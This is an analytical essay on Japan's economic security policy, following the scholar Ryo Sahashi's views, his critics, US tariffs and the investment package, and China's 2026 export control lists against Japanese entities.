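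Yuzo Murayama of Doshisha University was more favourable to the Act, though he thought its four parts had little to do with one another. In *Significance and Issues of the Economic Security Promotion Law* (2022), he calls the Act an "economic security box" into which later governments can put new measures. Because companies already have reasons to make their supply chains safer, he worried that the government may interfere too much if it cannot explain why and where it needs to step in. He was also concerned that the money for new technology had arrived before the think tank and councils that were supposed to choose what to spend it on.

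Sahashi touched on the same doubts when he asked about bringing factories back, but he was asking mainly about the United States. His question is not enough to count him as a critic of Japan's subsidies.

### How much openness to give up

Shiro Armstrong, an economist at the Australian National University, sees open trade as a source of security. In 2020 China restricted imports from Australia that had been worth A$17 billion. The pressure largely failed because Australian exporters found other buyers and the government could use the rules of the World Trade Organization. Armstrong compares Japan's protective measures to insurance, and asks whether their cost will rise and whether they will protect the country when needed.

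He cites Japan's own conduct in 2019, when Tokyo tightened controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed for chips and screens. The Korean government helped its companies find other suppliers, and some Japanese firms moved production to Korea to keep their customers. Kisaragi's Chinese customers have the same incentive to find other suppliers if they cannot count on a licence.

Investment screening also works against Japan's long effort to attract foreign investment, which is among the lowest in the world for the size of its economy. The 1 per cent threshold brought 56 per cent of listed companies under closer oversight, but the United States still did not include Japan among the countries whose investors get easier treatment from its screening committee.

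But Armstrong's figures on rare earths are less reassuring than his Australian case. Japan cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from over 95 per cent to around 50 per cent within two years of the 2010 crisis, but dependence then rose back above 70 per cent because Chinese material was cheap. The same open markets that helped Japan find other suppliers also led it back to China. Replacing a material that mostly comes from one country is a different problem from finding new buyers for Australian exports.

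Of these critics, Armstrong is probably the closest to Sahashi, who wrote in 2020 that Japan's main goal was a stable region whose economies depend on one another. A University of Tokyo project on US–China technology competition, which ran from 2019 to 2022, took a similar position. Its final summary calls it unproductive to see national security and global interdependence as a trade-off, and recommends seeking the best combination of the two. It adds that Japan should work with like-minded countries but also seek some cooperation with China, for instance on technical standards.

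Sahashi led the project's research team, under the overall direction of the political scientist Kiichi Fujiwara. The summary is weak evidence of Sahashi's own views, because the project had 29 researchers and Foreign Ministry funding, and the summary does not carry his signature. Its advice is also easier to give than to follow, because when METI refuses Kisaragi a licence, someone has to decide that security is worth more than that sale.

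### The case for stricter protection

A retired lieutenant general of the Air Self-Defense Force argued the opposite in 2022, in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan’s policy on China is critically lacking a military perspective*. He thought that military superiority would decide the rivalry between the United States and China, and that Japan had few people who could judge the military value of civilian technology. Russia's Orlan-10 drones, for example, carried a camera made in Japan and an engine developed there. He wanted security clearances, tighter control over access to sensitive technology, and a government that assesses the military value of companies' and laboratories' work.

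Sahashi worried most about universities. An education ministry survey had found that 43 Japanese universities had partnerships with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", Chinese universities that help to develop weapons. These partnerships gave Chinese military researchers opportunities to learn from Japan, but they do not show how much sensitive knowledge leaked, since an exchange agreement might cover anything from hypersonic flight to language teaching. Akira Igata, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, raised a related concern about joint research with Chinese companies at a 2023 webinar on the Act.

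Sahashi also takes the military side of the competition seriously, and his 2021 slides list military superiority among the main reasons for American policy. His clearest position on universities is still the joint memo of 2020, which favoured regulating researchers with military or intelligence links but not cutting off all scientific exchange. The general would probably accept this, but he would want the government to examine the remaining exchanges much more closely before deciding they were harmless.

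From 2022 Sahashi headed a second project at the university, again with Foreign Ministry funding, to identify weak points in supply chains and technologies that might face international controls. The summary of its final year, which ended in March 2025, emphasises preventing leaks more than the earlier summary does. As part of that year's programme, Sahashi moderated a public seminar on economic coercion and gave the opening and closing remarks at a closed seminar on building AI companies.

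## 2025 and 2026: an unpredictable Washington and Chinese pressure on Japan

Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and put tariffs of 10 to 50 per cent on products such as steel, aluminium, copper and cars, according to METI's *Update on Economic Security Policy* (2026). Japan agreed to invest heavily in the United States as part of a deal. On 5 September, as the two governments finished another round of tariff talks, Sahashi gave a talk in New York about the choices open to an ally in Japan's position.

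### Plans A, B and C

In *Talking Points*, the published excerpts from that talk, Sahashi discusses four courses for Japan. Under Plan A, Japan maintains its alliance with the United States and builds up its own forces. Plan A+ keeps the alliance and adds closer ties with other countries. Plan B is a foreign policy independent of Washington, and Plan C is siding with China.

Plan A is expensive. Japan was spending 1.8 per cent of GDP on defence, after decades below 1 per cent, and Sahashi thought the Trump administration wanted more than 3 or 3.5 per cent. He also thought Plan A was not enough, because Japan has to take care of the international order and its trade with China and the rest of the world.

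Plan A-plus therefore requires partners. Sahashi mentioned Britain, which had just sent an aircraft carrier to Tokyo, as well as Australia and perhaps South Korea. He admitted that they could not make up for what the United States was withdrawing, and called the arrangement an ad hoc solution, "but better than nothing". The plan also requires stable politics in Japan, which he could not promise. The ruling coalition had recently done badly in an upper house election in which Sanseito, a populist party with a "Japan First" message, won 9 million votes.

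Sahashi fears that Japan might drift into Plan B if its people stopped believing in the United States and could not believe in China either, but he does not work out what the plan would cost. Plan C would require the Japanese public to trust China, which he says it does not. He did not think anyone in Japan took either plan seriously.

On trade, Sahashi said there was "no legitimate reason" for Asian countries to give up the opportunities China offers. He said companies should diversify, as many already do, but he thought a message of pure decoupling would make it hard for Washington to work with its partners in Asia and Europe. He said he was not optimistic about finding common ground.

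Sahashi's advice for middle powers is mainly about international law. He argues that China does not openly promote autocracy, and that it accepts a rules-based order but dilutes it to "level one" when the G7 countries want level ten. He says Japan, Britain and other European countries should defend the stronger version even without American leadership, and must find more partners because they are too few. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *US–China Competition and the International Order*, a short summary of the event, also describes Japan as already trying to cooperate with the Global South and preserve free trade. Sahashi does not propose a particular trade agreement or a common list of technologies to protect.

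He does, however, point to a problem with the existing controls, which is that America's allies still had to follow economic security rules that the United States itself was relaxing. Washington had begun to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China, though not the fastest ones. Kisaragi, the invented maker of etching machines, could lose a Chinese order under controls that Japan had adopted at American urging, while an American chip company went back to selling in the same market.

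Sahashi called the investment agreement a good deal for the United States but not for Japan. Speaking as a taxpayer, he doubted that the money would be productive for Japan, and he complained that allies were worse off than non-allies.

### Paying to keep America engaged

Six months later he saw more value in the money. The United States was at war with Iran and wanted help in the Strait of Hormuz, which oil tankers use to leave the Gulf. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, met Trump in Washington on 19 March 2026. Sahashi (2026), in *Japan’s Security Policy Is Still Caught Between the Alliance and Domestic Reality*, cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Japanese opposed the war and only 9 per cent supported sending Japanese forces before a ceasefire. Takaichi could not offer troops, so her government joined European countries in a statement on the strait and brought a $550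 billion investment package, an approach Sahashi calls "alliance-hugging".

The package consists of joint projects financed by loans, guarantees and other instruments, so Sahashi does not see it as simply a gift. He writes that it may help Japanese companies into American industries that they have found hard to enter, and mentions small nuclear reactors as a promising case. But its main value at the summit was diplomatic, because it gave Japan room to refuse on Hormuz.

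This does not quite contradict what he said in New York, since a deal can be poor business and still be useful diplomacy. But it is hard to tell how much the money achieved, because Sahashi also credits Trump's long-standing regard for Japan and Trump's quarrels with European allies. Either might have produced a friendly summit for less money.

In his August 2026 article for Carnegie, Sahashi writes that Japan tries both to keep the United States engaged in the Indo-Pacific and to fill the gaps when American attention or resources go elsewhere, as they did during the Iran war. He treats the investments as part of the first effort, describing them as economic statecraft "intended to stabilize the alliance".

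The gaps he has in mind are mostly military. Chinese forces are increasingly active far out in the Pacific, where Japan has few radars. Japan has also loosened its rules on arms exports and is building defence ties with the Philippines, Indonesia, Australia and New Zealand. He sees Japan becoming an additional hub in a network still centred on the United States.

His evidence comes partly from interviews he and Ayumi Teraoka held with more than two dozen officials and politicians about the defence build-up of 2022. Many denied that Washington had pressed Japan directly. Sahashi thinks that they were right in a narrow sense, but that Tokyo had felt "political heat" from Washington and acted on it. He has no comparable interviews about the investment package, where American demands were far more open.

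Sahashi also argues that greater autonomy serves the alliance. His examples are cyber defence, intelligence, satellites and long-range missiles, which make Japan a more capable ally. The benefit is less clear for economic autonomy. A second source of rare earths would probably help the alliance too, because China would find it harder to pressure Japan into breaking with its allies. But a Japan that needed fewer American chips or cloud services would also find it easier to act independently of the United States. Sahashi said in New York that Japan was increasing its economic autonomy, but the August article does not discuss this difficulty.

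Sahashi concludes that Japan is upgrading Plan A to Plan A-plus and "has not yet fallen back to Plan B". Plan A-plus now includes Japan's own military efforts as well as the new partners. He predicts that Japan would have no choice but to take a different path if the alliance lost its credibility, for instance if it no longer seemed able to help defend Japanese territory. He does not say how Japan should prepare for that.

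### China's lists

The crisis with China began in November 2025, when Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan's forces to support American ones. Beijing demanded that she retract the statement, but she did not retract it.

On 6 January 2026 China's commerce ministry tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, banning sales for military purposes and for any other use that would help raise Japan's military strength. The lawyers Jun Suzuki and Naoko Takasaki (2026), in *The Intersection of Trade and Economic Security*, point out that the limits of the second category are unclear. Just Security's *Asia’s Administrative Arms Race* reports that Beijing also signalled stricter licensing for rare earths and that Japanese companies soon reported disruption.

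On 24 February the ministry put 20 Japanese companies and institutions on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list. According to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026), it added 20 more to each list on 29 June, bringing the total named to 80.

Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use goods to anyone on the control list, and foreigners may not pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them. The watch list is milder: if Kisaragi were on it, a Chinese supplier would need an individual licence to sell it dual-use parts. According to Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026), the supplier would have to submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the parts would not strengthen Japan's military. Kisaragi could apply to leave the list if it cooperated with Chinese checks.

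In September China also restricted imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, and Tokyo protested (Japan Today, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Relations were still cold on 18 November, when Takaichi shook hands with Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. Diplomatic sources thought formal talks unlikely (Japan Today, *Xi, Takaichi shake hands at APEC summit*).

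There is no readily available statement by Sahashi on these measures, although both of his 2026 articles appeared after the February lists.

### Two laws revised

The upper house passed the amended Economic Security Promotion Act on 10 June 2026, with the support of most opposition parties. The amendment extends the infrastructure rules to medical care, including some hospitals, and allows government support for services, as well as goods, that are essential to supply chains. It also lets the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation take more of the risk in important projects abroad, so that private investors are more willing to join.

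Two further changes are relevant to Murayama's complaint that the money for technology had arrived before the bodies meant to guide it. RIETI, where Sahashi once worked, will house a think tank on economic security directed by the Cabinet Secretariat, and officials and companies will meet in a new council. The amendments will take effect in stages, between one and eighteen months after promulgation, so the last of them may not take effect until about the end of 2027.

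The revision of investment screening was still before the upper house at the end of May. According to the Central News Agency's *Japan's Parliament Goes into Recess* (2026), parliament approved all 64 of the government's bills before it adjourned on 25 July, so the revision must have passed by then. The requirement that ministers reviewing a deal consult other agencies when necessary took effect on promulgation. The rest must take effect within a year of promulgation, but there is no readily available confirmation that it has.

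Suppose a foreign company owns part of Kisaragi, and a foreign fund buys at least half of the votes in the foreign company. The new rules bring this indirect purchase under review. They also cover someone in Japan who buys shares on a foreigner's behalf. If an investment did not need prior notification but later looks dangerous, the government can demand information and order the investor to sell.

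The revision also partly addresses Harada's criticism that officials extract pledges from investors without a clear legal basis. An investor who offers safeguards, such as not accessing secret technology, must now include them in the notification and give notice before changing them. This puts the practice into law, although investors still cannot know beforehand what officials will ask for.

Officials had already become stricter. On 22 April 2026 ministers formally recommended that an Asian private equity fund halt its takeover of a Japanese machine-tool maker, the first such recommendation since the J-Power case.

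Sahashi does not discuss either revision in his 2026 articles, and no other comment by him on them is readily available. The closest substitute is an April 2026 report by METI's panel on manufacturing, of which he is a member. According to METI's summary, the panel concluded that Japan cannot realistically make everything at home and should share production with other countries in ways that can survive geopolitical shocks. The panel also called for more support for basic chemicals, casting and forging. Much of this fits his views on trade, but the report is a joint one, so there is no way to tell what he contributed.

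### Does Plan A-plus tie Japan too closely to Washington?

Critics who think so usually target the government, not Sahashi. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, in *Revised Economic Security Law Enacted* (2026), says that the amended Act drafts companies and research institutions into the government's security strategy and follows the United States in splitting the world into blocs. From a very different standpoint, an article from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, says Takaichi faces both a more forceful China and an ally that may prove unreliable. It adds that Trump's new National Security Strategy hardly mentions the alliance with Japan, apart from a request for more defence spending.

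In October 2025 China imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, and its share price fell by 8 per cent. According to Just Security, companies from allied countries are now targets if they join the American defence industry. Some Japanese companies taking part in the $550 billion package could face the same risk.

Sahashi replies that Japan has no alternative to the United States and that it chooses to stay close for its own purposes. He can point to Hormuz, where Japan stayed out of a war that Washington wanted help with. He also explains that Tokyo, unlike European governments and Canada, avoids voicing doubts about Trump because doing so could weaken deterrence in Asia. But in March he wrote that it was unclear how long Japan could keep moving closer to Washington while refusing its most important demands.

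This is a good answer on military matters but a weaker one on trade and technology. A government that has no alternative and seldom complains in public cannot bargain very hard over tariffs or investment. Sahashi's example of lost credibility also concerns the defence of territory, so American economic demands could grow a great deal without clearly meeting his condition for changing course. He noted in 2025 that Washington was relaxing controls its allies still had to follow, but he has not said whether Japan should then relax its own.

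### How much openness will China allow?

In 2020 Sahashi expected "strategically non-sensitive" trade to continue, but what counts as non-sensitive now depends on China's list of sensitive products as well as Washington's. China Daily's *Justified, calibrated countermeasures aim to prompt Tokyo to rethink its path* (2026) says the February lists were aimed at organisations linked to Japan's military, while the June lists extended to shipbuilding, electronics and advanced machinery. It argues that military power now depends on industrial software, robotics and precision engineering, which make up a large part of Japan's industrial strengths.

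An article in *Gaiko* (2026) warns that the lists are more than measures against a few companies. It argues that China used to keep Japan's place in its security policy deliberately vague and has now openly marked the country as a concern. Nishihama (2026), in *China's Commerce Ministry Bans Dual-Use Exports to 20 Japanese Companies and Organisations*, expected little damage in the short term but thought Japan could not avoid reducing its exposure to China. Public opinion may narrow the options further. The China scholar Kokubun (2026), in *The more China makes claims of Japanese militarism*, says such accusations increase hostility to China in Japan.

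Beijing insists that trade is unaffected where it is normal, and some Japanese specialists still see room for such trade. *China Policy in 2026 and Its Short- and Long-Term Design* (2026), by the Nakasone Peace Institute's study group on China and Taiwan, recommends close and healthy economic relations with China and less dependence on it for particular goods. It also suggests continuing joint projects in other countries, which Abe tried in 2018.

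Sahashi took a similar position in New York, where he said he wanted companies to diversify without leaving China. But he spoke two months before Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan and four months before the first controls. He does not return to the question in his later articles, so his texts offer only a general reply to this objection. Diversification is also slow. According to Just Security, Japan depended on China for 60 per cent of its rare earths in 2023. When China restricted rare earth exports in April 2025, in a dispute mainly with the United States, its exports of magnets to Japan fell by more than 90 per cent within two months.

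Japan's work with middle powers has gone further, at least in official statements. Between March and May 2026 Japan issued statements against economic coercion with Canada, France, Australia and the European Union, and the G7 trade ministers said they were ready to act if necessary. China published its second set of lists a few weeks later. Members of a METI advisory council had discussed stronger responses in April. One suggested a measure like the EU's anti-coercion instrument, which allows the EU to retaliate, while another thought the best defence was to find other markets. Sahashi's emphasis on partners and trade is closer to the second idea, but he has not said whether Japan should also be able to retaliate.
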